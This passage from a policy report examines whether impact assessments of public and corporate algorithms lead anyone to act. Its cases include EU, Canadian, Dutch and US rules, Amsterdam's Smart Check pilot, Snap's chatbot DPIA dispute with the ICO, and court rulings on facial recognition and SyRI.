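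Sharing assessments would reduce their cost. Straatman and colleagues suggest looking into whether municipalities that use the same algorithm could reuse all or part of each other's assessments, possibly with the supplier's help. This would work well for the technical questions but less well for consultation, because applicants in different cities may face different forms, languages and caseworkers.

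Another way to save money is to consult only on the riskiest systems. All the organisations in the Dutch pilots said that the full process was not feasible for every potentially high-risk algorithm, and they saw a need for a quick scan to decide which ones should go through it. But some had found it hard to tell in advance whether an algorithm affected a fundamental right at all. Staff would do the quick scan alone, so they could easily screen out an algorithm whose harm only the applicants would have noticed.

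## How a finding reaches the person who decides

Suppose the city's team records in its assessment that the benefit score wrongly flags single mothers three and a half times as often as other applicants. Someone who can hold back the software or pay for a fix still has to read the finding and act on it. If nobody does, the outcome depends on the default in the rules, and the defaults differ a lot.

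| Regime | Who has to respond | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| FRIA (EU AI Act, Article 27) | Nobody. The regulator only receives a notice | The city can use the system |
| AIA (Canada, April 2024 rules) | The deputy head at Level III, the Treasury Board at Level IV | Levels III and IV wait for approval. Levels I and II go ahead with the safeguards for their level |
| FRAIA (Netherlands) | Nobody, unless the organisation appoints someone | The project continues |
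| US federal guidance on high-impact AI | An official who signs to accept the risk | The agency has to stop using the system |

In Canada, a finding reaches a senior official only through the questionnaire score. If a department discovers that its tool treats one group worse than another, it changes an answer in the questionnaire. The new answer may raise the impact level, and the higher level may bring in the deputy head. If the level stays the same, the same people decide. A finding from a DPIA can reach the data protection authority only if the controller admits that a high risk remains.

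### Findings that nobody had to act on

A Dutch team that completes a FRAIA writes down its conclusions, and the organisation decides what to do with them. In an interview about the pilots, Straatman described the FRAIA as a way for a project team to decide whether to continue with an algorithm. But a project team can't always make that decision alone. If our city's council had already approved the software, the team would have no power to hold back the launch, even if everyone on it agreed that the false alarms were a serious problem.

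Straatman also said that the FRAIA often remains a one-off exercise, and named Rotterdam as a better example. Rotterdam first scans every algorithm it has or plans to develop to see which ones need a FRAIA. For those that do, someone has to sign off on the results and is accountable for them. Other organisations often lack this step.

A signature doesn't stop a project by itself, but the person who signs knows that a councillor who later asks why the software went live will be given their name. Much depends on who signs. A head of fraud control who has promised savings will probably worry less about false alarms than a manager who deals with the complaints. The arrangement is sensible, but its results are unknown, because Straatman gave no figures on how often someone in Rotterdam has refused to sign or demanded changes.

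An organisation can also have a clear finding and not act on it. One employer in the FRA study measured gender and age bias in its system and introduced no new measures. This could be defensible if, for example, the differences were tiny. But if they were large, Article 27 would not have helped, because it doesn't cover most private employers and doesn't require the deployers it does cover to reduce a bias they have found.

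Part of the problem may be that managers don't know what to do about a finding. FRA found that greater awareness of discrimination did not necessarily lead to better safeguards. Providers and deployers had few examples of measures that work, and many relied on human oversight. FRA warns that people tend to trust a system's output too much. In our city, a caseworker already looks at every high score, so adding human oversight would change little for the families waiting for their money.

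### The American rule: comply or stop

US federal agencies have a much stricter default. It began with *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2024 memo known as M-24-10 from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum safeguards to AI that affected people's rights or safety. If they missed the deadline, they had to stop using the AI until they complied.

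The Trump administration replaced this memo on 3 April 2025 with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. It calls the riskiest systems "high-impact" and gave agencies 365 days to document the safeguards. If a high-impact use does not meet these requirements, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality".

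Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, find the continuity between the two memos more striking than the changes. Friedler contributed to the first memo while working at the White House and has some stake in its legacy, but the texts support this reading. The new memo gives less weight to bias and equity, and it dropped many education uses, such as software that detects cheating, from the list of uses that OMB presumes to be risky. It kept the duty to comply or stop, but gave agencies that had missed the December 2024 deadline another 16 months.

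The safeguards include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and, where appropriate, a way to appeal. The impact assessment covers the expected benefits compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, and the costs. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it. The agency must pass the reviewer's comments to the official who accepts the risk, and that official must sign.

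This is a better route for a finding than anything in Article 27. If our city were a federal agency and its reviewer wrote that nobody had tested the score on single mothers, the official could not later deny receiving the comment, but could still sign. OMB also encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for the results the AI is supposed to deliver, so the head of the benefits office could be signing off on a tool meant to clear the office's own backlog.

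The memo also gives agencies several ways to keep using a system without all the safeguards:

- The agency can decide that the system is not high-impact. It is high-impact only if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. If the use is on OMB's list, an official must document the decision in writing for the agency's chief AI officer.
- The agency can run the system as a pilot of limited scale and duration, if the chief AI officer certifies it. People should be able to opt out when possible.
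- The chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system. This takes a written risk assessment showing that the safeguard would increase the overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that it is still valid.

Agencies must publish a summary and justification of every waiver and every decision that a listed use is not high-impact, which makes these exceptions more visible than most of the choices described so far. However, the chief AI officer who grants them is also the person OMB asks to "champion" the agency's AI goals. Intelligence agencies don't have to apply the safeguards at all.

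### What agencies did by April 2026

The deadline was 3 April 2026. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the government technology news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared their answers with their public lists of AI uses.

| Agency | What it did |
|---|---|
| Labor | Paused or ended every use that fell short; has one high-impact use left |
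| Veterans Affairs | Reported on the safeguards for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| State | Retired one high-impact use that had been a pilot; listed no appeal process for the other two |
| NASA | Removed uses that fell short; had not finished the monitoring plan or independent review for its one high-impact use |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use still lacked some safeguards |
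| Energy | Reclassified two deployed uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact; used one waiver |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Published no update |

The rule probably stopped some systems. The four at Veterans Affairs were about 4% of its deployed high-impact uses, if the 90 don't include them. But the agencies did not tell FedScoop whether they had found a harm or had not finished the work. An agency has to stop using a system if it misses a step, so either an unfinished form or a bad result can lead to a stop. Under the memo, agencies must also stop using AI when they can't adequately reduce its risks, but they judge this themselves.

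The reclassifications are hard to judge too. Copilot mostly helps staff write and search, so Energy may just have corrected an overcautious label. The label on the records system may have been overcautious too. But both agencies relabelled systems around the time the label would have meant more work for them.

The Department of Energy waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents for past lessons at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it had labelled the tool as not high-impact and so apparently didn't need a waiver. FedScoop found that most agencies did not mention waivers at all. Agencies seldom need one, because deciding that a system isn't high-impact removes all the safeguards at once and doesn't have to be renewed every year.

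The memo has no procedure for extending the deadline. The five departments with no public update may have met it without saying so, but Justice is one of them, and several of its agencies described their required assessments as still in progress, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

The government-wide figures look worse. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, more than double the 1,757 of the year before. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 445 high-impact uses in the same inventory. Agencies reported a finished impact assessment for only 37 of these and an unfinished one for 91, and left the answer blank for the other 317. They reported an established appeal process for 16 of the 445.

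Those numbers probably overstate the failure. Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445 and added its safeguard answers only around the April deadline, so the government-wide file may contain its older, blank entries. Many high-impact uses were also not yet deployed, and an agency doesn't have to finish the assessment until it deploys the system. Still, even if Veterans Affairs had finished every assessment it left blank, about 100 blanks would remain at other agencies.

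The inventory lists another 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. That is far more than the handful of waivers, which suggests that the definition of "high-impact" matters more in practice than the power to grant waivers.

The inventory also lists 314 retired uses. Most were probably never high-impact, and the total doesn't show why agencies gave them up. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to list a retired use in only one more inventory, so anyone who wants to know what the rule stopped will have to save each year's file.

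### Homeland Security after the deadline

The Department of Homeland Security is the hardest test of the rule because it uses AI on people with a lot to lose. In January 2026 it listed 51 active high-impact uses and 46 others that it had presumed were high-impact but then decided were not, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The 46 included ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that helps immigration officers extract information from records. The department reasoned that ELITE only outputs addresses, which are not a principal basis for a decision.

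One of the 51 was Mobile Fortify, an app that compares a person's face or fingerprints with government records. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the border agency had used it since May 2025. By January, ICE had not finished the impact assessment, identified the app's potential effects, or set up a fail-safe or a way to appeal. When FedScoop reported on the April deadline, it described the app as still in use, so the default had not visibly stopped it. M-25-21 governs agencies' own use of AI and gives the public no rights, so a person whom the app misidentifies can't rely on the memo to have it switched off.

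The department published its update in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes these changes:

- It had filled in most of the safeguard answers for its high-impact uses.
- The border agency downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard answers it had given before. This seems to fall short of OMB's requirement to publish a justification.
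- ICE moved its licence plate tool back to a pilot, which exempts it from the safeguards. The tool had been operational since September 2025, about ten months earlier.
- The Transportation Security Administration raised a screening tool called Answer Engine to high-impact and described its safeguards, but marked the appeal process as not applicable.
- ICE retired two high-impact uses: a résumé screener and the "Hurricane Score".

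The Hurricane Score is the clearest candidate for a system that the rule ended. ICE had used it since February 2019 to rate people who stay in the community while their immigration cases proceed. Scores ran from one to five, with a higher score indicating a higher predicted risk of absconding. ICE retired it between January and July 2026, the period in which it had to complete the safeguards or stop using the system.

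The timing is consistent with the memo having prompted the decision, but the department gave no reason. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, guessed that the score had not helped ICE in the way it intended. If so, ICE might have dropped it without the memo. But ICE had kept the score for seven years, and an agency may notice that it can't document an old tool's benefit only when it is required to do so.

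ICE retired the résumé screener after about six months. It had started using the tool in January, when the testing, impact assessment and independent review were all unfinished. NBC News had reported that an error in an AI screening tool sent recruits to offices without training, though it is unclear whether this was the same tool. Public criticism of ICE's rapid hiring might explain the retirement just as well as the assessment does.

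Stopping a system can also cause harm. The Coast Guard retired a high-impact tool that detected people in distress in the water. If the tool worked well and the Coast Guard gave it up over unfinished paperwork, the rule made people less safe. The waiver exists for this situation, so a sensible agency should have used it. The inventory doesn't show whether the tool worked or what replaced it.

Later guidance from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, weakens the default further. OPM has advised agencies that AI used in hiring is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result (OPM's *use of artificial intelligence in the federal hiring process*). It argues that the official's own review then justifies the decision. That is reasonable if the official reads the applications, but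 an official with 500 applications and a ranked list has little time to do so. ICE could also now argue that a new résumé screener doesn't need the safeguards that the old one did.

Homeland Security also has a new AI directive, which took effect in September 2026. Its chief AI officer can now waive any of the directive's requirements, including its ban on using AI for improper mass surveillance. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop (*What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, 2026). Bowman pointed out that the waiver needs no independent review and has no expiry date. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply to the minimum safeguards. The power matters most for prohibitions the department set for itself.

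### Smart Check in Amsterdam

The best-documented case of tests changing a system comes from Amsterdam's welfare department. In 2021, the city began an experiment with a model called Smart Check, which it wanted to pick out social assistance applications that needed further investigation without violating applicants' rights. Our invented city's benefit score is very similar.

Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about each application and learned from historical data which applications had required further investigation, according to its entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register. An employee of the enforcement department then checked the application. The city analysed the model for bias on characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality. According to the entry, the city would determine after a pilot whether this way of working was better for the people of Amsterdam.

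In response to a public records request, the city gave journalists several versions of the model and data on how it had evaluated real applicants. The journalists, from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, reported in 2025 that officials had followed emerging best practice and invested a great deal of time and money. The sequence of events, according to a project summary by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, was as follows:

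1. The city tested the model and found biased results.
2. It revised the model.
3. It tried the revised model on live applications in a pilot.
4. Some biases remained, including one against women.
5. The city scrapped the system.

The bias test made a difference at the second step, because checking only whether the model found the right applications would not have given the city that reason to change it. The revision is about as clear a case as this field has of an assessment causing a redesign.

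It is harder to say how much the bias findings affected the final decision. The pilot showed that the model was neither fair nor effective, and a city has little reason to keep software that doesn't work, even if it is unbiased. Politics could also have influenced the decision. *Applied ethics for government algorithms & AI projects* (Muis, Schäfer and Straatman, 2024) describes how the Dutch child benefit scandal made government organisations more sensitive to ethical problems with data and AI. An alderman in 2015 might have kept a model with the same results.

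The pilot's main contribution was probably the decision that came after it. The city had announced in advance that it would decide at the end whether to continue, and it could continue only if someone concluded that Smart Check was better than the old process. When a project continues by default after a test, someone has to argue for stopping it, usually against colleagues who have worked on it for years.

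The case also shows why a test on old data is not enough. Suppose a city tests its model on 200 honest women and 200 honest men, and the model wrongly flags 20 of each. The measured gap is zero, but with groups this small the true gap could be almost six percentage points in either direction. Old files may also differ from new applications, and they record whom caseworkers chose to investigate, so the model can learn the caseworkers' prejudices along with their skill. Scrapping the model did not necessarily make the process fair, because the caseworkers whose past choices trained it went back to choosing by themselves.

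The pilot used real applications, so some people may have faced an unnecessary investigation before the city stopped it. A city can avoid this by running the model on new applications without showing caseworkers the scores, then comparing the scores with their decisions. This would show whom the model flags, but not how caseworkers react to its scores.

### Google's celebrity recognition service

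A private company can also let an assessment shape a product even when no law requires it to. Google planned a service that would identify celebrities in films and television programmes, so that media companies could search and reuse their footage. During development, it commissioned BSR, a corporate social responsibility consultancy, to assess the service's effect on human rights (Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee, in *Google's Human Rights by Design*).

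BSR saw several dangers. Nobody agrees on who counts as a celebrity, so the database could include children or people who never chose public life. Customers could use the service on closed-circuit television footage instead of films, or to find and harass people. BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019), the published summary, pairs most of its recommendations with Google's response:

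| BSR's recommendation | Google's response |
|---|---|
| Limit the content that customers may analyse | Contract terms that allow only professionally filmed media that the customer owns or has consent to use |
| Define "celebrity" narrowly | Include only people whose main profession involves voluntarily attracting media attention |
| Let celebrities opt out | Remove people from the database on request |
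| Choose which customers may buy the service | Sell only to entertainment, media and sports companies that declare a permitted use, with an internal team to oversee this |
| Review real uses with customers and train them | None in the published summary |

These are specific changes that an engineer or a salesperson can carry out. A police force, for example, would not qualify as a customer. Google Cloud credited BSR with an "essential role" in shaping the service's capabilities and policies, and Google's *Respecting rights* later described the assessment as helping the company build a product in a sensitive area.

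Some of this would probably have happened without the assessment. Google had designed the service for media companies from the start and licensed the images in its database, so it had commercial and copyright reasons to limit customers and content. The narrow definition and the opt-out look more like BSR's contribution, since neither makes the product easier to sell. The summary doesn't include the plan from before the assessment, which would be needed to confirm this. Google paid for the assessment, though BSR kept editorial control, and both had reasons to present it as a success.

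BSR had no power to block the product, but it did not need it, because Google asked for advice early, when the definition of "celebrity" was still easy to change, and the product team worked with BSR throughout. A company that only wanted a document for its files would not work this way, so the case shows what an assessment can do for a willing client.

BSR's assessment did not cover how accurately the service recognised people, which Google checked separately. It warned that such products may work better for some groups, such as people of certain races, than for others, but gave no error rates. The summary came out in October 2019, when Google launched the service, so the table lists Google's intended responses. BSR noted that Google has little insight into how customers use the service, which makes it hard to check whether they keep to the terms.

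## What publication, regulators, courts and the press add

People outside an organisation may act on a finding when nobody inside does. A lawyer can use the assessment to question a decision, and a regulator or a judge can force the organisation to change the system. But outsiders first have to know that the system exists, and most organisations don't publish their assessments.

### Reading a published assessment

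Canadian departments have to publish their algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs), so Canada is the best place to see what outsiders do with them. William Tao, a lawyer in British Columbia, represents immigrants and refugees whose applications may pass through the immigration department's automated tools. The AIAs are the main public source of information about those tools, according to Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*. Nearly half of the published AIAs came from that department.

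Tao has criticised the AIA process, but the document he welcomed most was the Gender-based Analysis Plus attached to the AIA for a tool that sorts work permit applications from young people. The department had published it by March 2024. Tao and other lawyers had asked for such analyses before, with little success. They learned from this one that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool categorises applicants.

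If the department refuses a client, a lawyer can use that information to ask which category the tool chose and whether the client's country of origin played a part. The questionnaire answers alone would rarely prompt such a precise question. But Kaye describes no case in which a lawyer overturned a refusal this way, so the evidence supports the claim that publication informs people, but not that it changes decisions.

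DPIAs are much harder to get. The GDPR doesn't require controllers to publish them, although EU regulators suggested in their 2017 guidelines that controllers consider publishing at least a summary. In June 2023 someone asked the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, for the titles and copies of the riskiest DPIAs it had received in the previous financial year. The ICO (2023) refused, because its staff commit a crime if they disclose, without lawful authority, what a business tells them. It also refused a later request for the DPIAs submitted since 2019 (ICO's *IC-389613-Y3P2* (2025)).

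If the organisation is a public body, it is usually better to ask it directly. Bits of Freedom (2024), a Dutch digital rights group, filed an open-government request for the police's DPIA on new uses of facial recognition, along with their data protection officer's advice. The group knew what to ask for only because the press had reported on the experiments. Private companies don't have to answer such requests.

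### What the EU database will show

The FRIA summary that a public authority must enter in the EU database could be very short, because the AI Act sets no minimum length or level of detail. If the authority has done a DPIA, it must summarise that too. Our city could write that it "identified a risk of indirect discrimination, which human oversight reduces", and leave out how often the score wrongly flags single mothers.

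A mother whose payments have stopped could learn from even a vague entry that the city uses a score and that a full assessment exists. Her lawyer could then request the assessment under freedom of information law, or ask an equality body to get it from the market surveillance authority.

The public part of the database leaves out several groups of deployers. Banks and insurers that must carry out a FRIA don't have to register their use, because that duty covers only public authorities and those acting for them. For systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, Article 49(4) moves the entry to a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, and the entry doesn't include the summaries of the FRIA and the DPIA.

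Police forces can reasonably argue for some secrecy, since a detailed description of a fraud or border tool could help people evade it. A short summary of the risks to asylum seekers seems much less likely to do that. In Canada, Tao can read an AIA on the software that sorts his clients' applications, but a lawyer in the EU will have no right to read the equivalent assessment of software that analyses an asylum seeker's dialect.

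### Article 36 and the last column of the table

The only built-in way for a DPIA to reach an outsider with power is through Article 36 of the GDPR, which requires the controller to consult the data protection authority if the DPIA indicates a high risk "in the absence of measures taken by the controller" (*Article 36 Prior consultation*, the UK version of the text). Regulators read this as the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards. Read literally, it could also mean the risk before any safeguards, which would send every serious DPIA to the regulator.

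A typical DPIA lists each risk in a table, with its likelihood, its severity, a safeguard, and the residual risk rated low, medium or high. If our city rates the residual risk from false alarms as high, it has to send the regulator the DPIA and a description of its safeguards, then wait at least several weeks for a response, which may be an objection. If it rates the risk as medium, it can launch immediately. The assessors have to judge whether a harm is "probable" or "possible" after caseworkers have had a day of training, and everyone involved wants the project to go ahead.

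Controllers seldom consult. The ICO (2023) gave these figures for the UK:

| Period | DPIAs sent to the ICO under Article 36 |
|---|---|
| May 2018 to March 2019 | 4 |
| 2019/20 | 3 |
| 2020/21 | 10 |
| 2021/22 | 4 |
| 2022/23 | 6 |
| April to mid-October 2023 | 3 |

That makes 30 in almost five and a half years, for every company and public body in the country. The number of real cases may be slightly lower, because for 2022/23 the ICO counted only four consultations in which the controller could not reduce a high risk. The other two that year may not have met the threshold, since the ICO first decides whether to accept a DPIA for consultation.

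In the Netherlands, controllers consulted the regulator three times in 2023. In *Gegevensbescherming*, a legal review of the year, Barkhuysen, Bastiaans and colleagues (2025) call this rather few and think the procedure has not really come into use. By comparison, central government alone told the Court of Audit in 2024 that it had assessed the risks of 132 AI systems, mostly through DPIAs.

The number of consultations would also be low if controllers redesigned their riskiest projects until the risk really was medium, because they would then have no reason to consult the regulator. The counts alone don't show whether this is happening or controllers are rating their risks too optimistically. A regulator could find out by re-rating a random sample of DPIAs that ended in "medium", which would cost far less than investigating every controller.

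Draft laws offer a useful comparison, because the GDPR requires governments to submit those on personal data to the regulator, whatever risk the minister thinks they pose. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, completed 84 such reviews in 2024. It objected to 12 drafts as submitted, had serious comments on 29 and had no comments on 22. It says its reviews usually lead to changes in the draft, some of them far-reaching. So the regulator found serious problems in about half of the drafts that governments had to send it. Draft laws differ from DPIAs, but it would be surprising if only three Dutch projects in a year had problems as serious.

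### Police forces and prior consultation

The rules for police are slightly stricter. The Law Enforcement Directive, the GDPR's counterpart for police and criminal justice, also requires consultation when the type of processing itself involves a high risk, especially if it uses new technology. On paper, at least, a police force can't avoid this by pointing to its safeguards.

EDPB (2026), the board of EU data protection authorities, surveyed its members on the period from January 2022 to August 2025. Police or other criminal justice bodies had used the consultation procedure in 16 member states but not in the other 11. Nine authorities had been consulted about new technologies such as AI, biometrics and facial recognition cameras. Only eight had listed the kinds of processing that always need consultation. It seems unlikely that no police force in those 11 countries started any risky processing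 in more than three and a half years, but the survey did not cover cases that should have reached the regulator and didn't.

Prior consultation can lead a regulator to object clearly to a system that internal reviewers approved. According to Bits of Freedom, the Dutch police received six internal applications for new uses of facial recognition and approved at least one, for a system called FaceF1nder. In 2024, after a prior consultation, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, advised against using it. The advice doesn't by itself forbid the police to use the system.

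### Snap's chatbot

The fullest public account of a disputed DPIA concerns "My AI", a chatbot that Snap built on OpenAI's language models for its messaging app, Snapchat. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK when the chatbot was new (ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023)). Snap first considered such a feature in January 2023. The first DPIA is dated 24 February, and the chatbot launched for paying subscribers on 27 February. While only subscribers had it, more than a third of its daily UK users were aged 13 to 17.

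The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) describes what happened next:

1. Snap opened the chatbot to all UK users on 19 April 2023 and met the ICO the following day, at a meeting it had asked for in March.
2. The ICO asked to see the DPIA. Snap declined at first, saying that the document was still changing.
3. In May the ICO issued a formal demand. Snap handed over four versions, three of them initially with passages blacked out.
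4. In October the ICO issued a preliminary notice. It proposed to stop Snap from processing UK users' data for the chatbot until the ICO had approved a new DPIA.
5. Snap delivered a fifth DPIA on 22 November.
6. In May 2024 the ICO decided that the fifth version complied with the law and closed the case without a penalty.

All four early versions of the DPIA rated the residual risk to users aged 13 to 17 as "high" and marked it as "accepted". A controller must consult the regulator when the residual risk is high, so by its own assessment Snap appeared to have launched without a required consultation. Snap replied that the rating was a mistake. In a signed statement, a senior executive said that meetings before the launch had found the risk to be medium, and that someone had recorded it wrongly in the first version and nobody had noticed in the next three.

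The ICO accepted Snap's explanation that the "high" rating was an error, although it remarked on inconsistencies in Snap's account and on such an important error surviving four versions of a process that Snap called rigorous. If the explanation is true, nobody at Snap read the most important cell in the table closely in the three months after launch, which suggests that the DPIA had little to do with how the company decided. If it isn't true, Snap knew the risk was high and launched anyway. Other companies' lawyers will probably respond by checking that the last column says "medium".

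The fifth DPIA was much better. The early versions rated likelihood and severity in single words without giving reasons. The new one set out step by step what data goes to OpenAI, what goes to Microsoft (which supplies the advertising), and how long each company keeps it. It described seven risks, such as teenagers relying on the chatbot for emotional support or sharing too much. For each risk, Snap gave its reasons for the rating, the safeguards, and the alternatives it had considered and rejected. It also went through all 15 principles of the ICO's code on children's data.

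The product changed less, and only two changes clearly came after the preliminary notice. In December 2023 Snap rewrote the message shown to first-time users of the chatbot. An earlier version had told users not to share confidential or sensitive information, but Snap had moved that warning to a support page without explaining why. In February 2024 Snap told the ICO that parents could now switch the chatbot on or off in their teenager's account. The fifth DPIA lists other protections for teenagers, such as telling the model that a user is under 18, but Snap had already described that one to the ICO in July 2023, before the notice.

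The case produced two new safeguards, and the parental switch is a meaningful one, but Snap did not stop, delay or narrow the chatbot. It is uncertain how much of the change the ICO caused, since parents and journalists had criticised the chatbot from the start and Snap might have added the switch anyway. The first four DPIAs don't seem to have changed anything, and Snap responded instead to the threat of having to turn the feature off.

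The decision also shows that a regulator may need to judge little of what a company concludes about risk. The ICO examined whether Snap had assessed the risks, and expressly made no finding on several of Snap's conclusions, including its view that people are, if anything, more careful with a chatbot than with a search engine. The ICO (2024) publicly called the investigation a "warning shot for industry", but the warning was about doing the assessment properly. A company that thoroughly assesses a risky product, rates the remaining risk as medium and launches it has little to fear from this precedent.

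### Penalties for a missing assessment

Regulators do punish organisations that skip the DPIA. In the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, the Dutch police used camera cars in Rotterdam to enforce distancing rules without first doing a DPIA, and the regulator fined the police chief €50,000. In October 2024 a court in The Hague cut the fine to €30,000, partly because the police had used the cars at the beginning of the outbreak. More than four years had passed by then, so the fine could only influence later decisions.

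In July 2024 the ICO reprimanded Chelmer Valley High School in Essex, which had started using facial recognition for canteen payments without a DPIA. A reprimand carries no fine. The largest penalty of this kind came in November 2025, when Spain's data protection authority fined the airport operator Aena about €10 million over facial recognition at boarding. Aena had prepared assessments, but the authority found that they did not meet Article 35's requirements.

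More generally, regulators often fault organisations for weak risk assessment. In *The Many Shades of Impact Assessments*, Dewitte (2024) reviewed 177 decisions from 24 countries on the duty to build data protection into a system from the start, and the failing regulators found most often was a missing or inadequate risk assessment. In one case, Irish regulators found that Facebook had not properly considered the risks to children when Instagram published the contact details of those who switched to a business account. Dewitte chose decisions about one duty, so the sample shows which failings regulators find when they investigate, but not how often they catch a missing data protection impact assessment.

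Regulators don't investigate very often. The *Alternative ICO Annual Report* (2024) from Open Rights Group, a British campaign group, counted four data protection fines against private organisations in the ICO's last financial year. The Dutch regulator says it has almost no capacity left to start investigations of its own. Such investigations matter for AI because people who don't know that a system has scored them won't complain. If a regulator that can't investigate DPIAs also receives thousands of FRIA forms from December 2027, it will probably read very few of them.

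Canada provides less evidence. In September 2023 a member of parliament asked the government which departments had broken the Directive on Automated Decision-Making and with what consequences. The immigration department (IRCC) replied in *CIMM* (2023) that neither it nor any employee had been found in breach. It had received a perfect score on the Directive in the government's review of how departments are managed. The reply covers only IRCC and the refugee board, which reported no AIAs and no purchases of AI services.

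The department may well have followed all the rules, but the reply doesn't mention an investigation that would confirm this. It lists seven AIAs, four for systems that use AI and three for systems that don't, all rated Level II. Under the rules of the time, that was the highest level at which a department needed neither a human decision-maker nor the approval of its most senior official. There could be a good reason for the ratings, since at least one of the tools only makes positive findings about eligibility, but an inspector might still want to check them against the answers.

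### A facial recognition case in Wales

Courts can examine an assessment more closely than most regulators do, if somebody brings a case. South Wales Police used cameras in public places to compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner whom the cameras had probably scanned in Cardiff, sued with help from the rights group Liberty. He argued that the force's DPIA was inadequate.

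Bridges lost in the High Court in 2019. The court held that a controller must "exercise reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry and consideration", and found that the police had done so. The ICO still quoted that standard in the Snap decision. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal disagreed with the High Court, in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*. It held that the use of the system breached the right to private life because the rules left individual officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on the list and where to place the cameras. Because the police had written the DPIA on the assumption that there was no such breach, it failed to assess the risks properly or to set out measures against them.

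The court rejected the DPIA because it rested on a mistake about the law. Better drafting would not have fixed that, but a DPIA that took the right to private life seriously might have led the force to write tighter rules before it started using the software. The court also found that the police had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex, and held that the manufacturer's secrecy about its training data did not excuse them from finding out.

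The force did not appeal. It paused its use of the cameras and rewrote its policies. The force and London's Metropolitan Police had the National Physical Laboratory test the software. In April 2023 the laboratory reported no statistically significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups or between men and women at the recommended setting. At looser settings, the software wrongly matched Black people more often. By May 2023 the force was scanning crowds again, including outside a Beyoncé concert in Cardiff.

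The lawsuit led to a delay, some new limits and one important safeguard, which was evidence to help officers choose a setting. It did not end facial recognition in Wales, and a force with a lawful policy and a test report is in a stronger position to expand its use. Bridges would presumably not consider that a victory. Still, a tested system is better for people on the street than an untested one, and the original assessment had not led the police to order the test.

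### The Dutch cases

SyRI was a Dutch government system that linked data on benefits, taxes, housing and other matters to flag people who might be committing fraud. The government used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups and two well-known writers sued the state, and in February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had refused to disclose the risk model and indicators, so neither the court nor the people concerned could check how the system worked.

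The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended completely, partly because of the secrecy around it. If the state had published a serious assessment of the model, it might have kept the system in some form. Four years later the Dutch parliament took up the idea again in a broader law on data sharing between public bodies, which opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI".

In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back large sums, ruining many of them. Its risk model took into account whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. Over several years, members of parliament, a lawyer for some of the parents, and journalists from Trouw and RTL Nieuws uncovered the scandal, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

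In 2022 the Dutch data protection regulator fined the tax administration €3.7 million over its blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Of that, €450,000 was for waiting more than a year to ask its own data protection officer for advice on the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). By then the list had been in use for years. In an honest DPIA at the start, the administration would have had to explain why it needed the list, but we can't know whether officials under political pressure to catch fraudsters would have acted on it.

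### Journalists and students

The press can also act much faster than a regulator. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used an algorithm to choose which students to check for fraud involving the grant for living away from home. In June 2023 journalists reported that the students accused of fraud came mostly from migrant families. The minister suspended the algorithm within days. When the regulator published its findings in November 2024, the algorithm was no longer in use.

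Those findings are useful because they explain what was wrong with the algorithm. According to Barkhuysen and colleagues, it gave students a higher score if they were younger, lived close to their parents, or were in vocational education instead of at a university. None of these factors is ethnicity, but the regulator still found direct discrimination without an objective justification. It also found indirect discrimination, since students with a non-European background scored higher and so faced more checks. An assessor who asked how each factor was distributed among the students could have found this at the start. But if officials wrote these rules by hand, DUO might not have to carry out a FRIA for such an algorithm.

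A regulator's warning sometimes changes decisions without a penalty. In 2024 the Dutch regulator warned local authorities that certain smart traffic lights communicate with road users' phones and could collect a lot of information about their movements. Several municipalities began to reconsider the lights, and Amsterdam announced in early 2025 that it would not extend their use.

### What ended the cancelled systems

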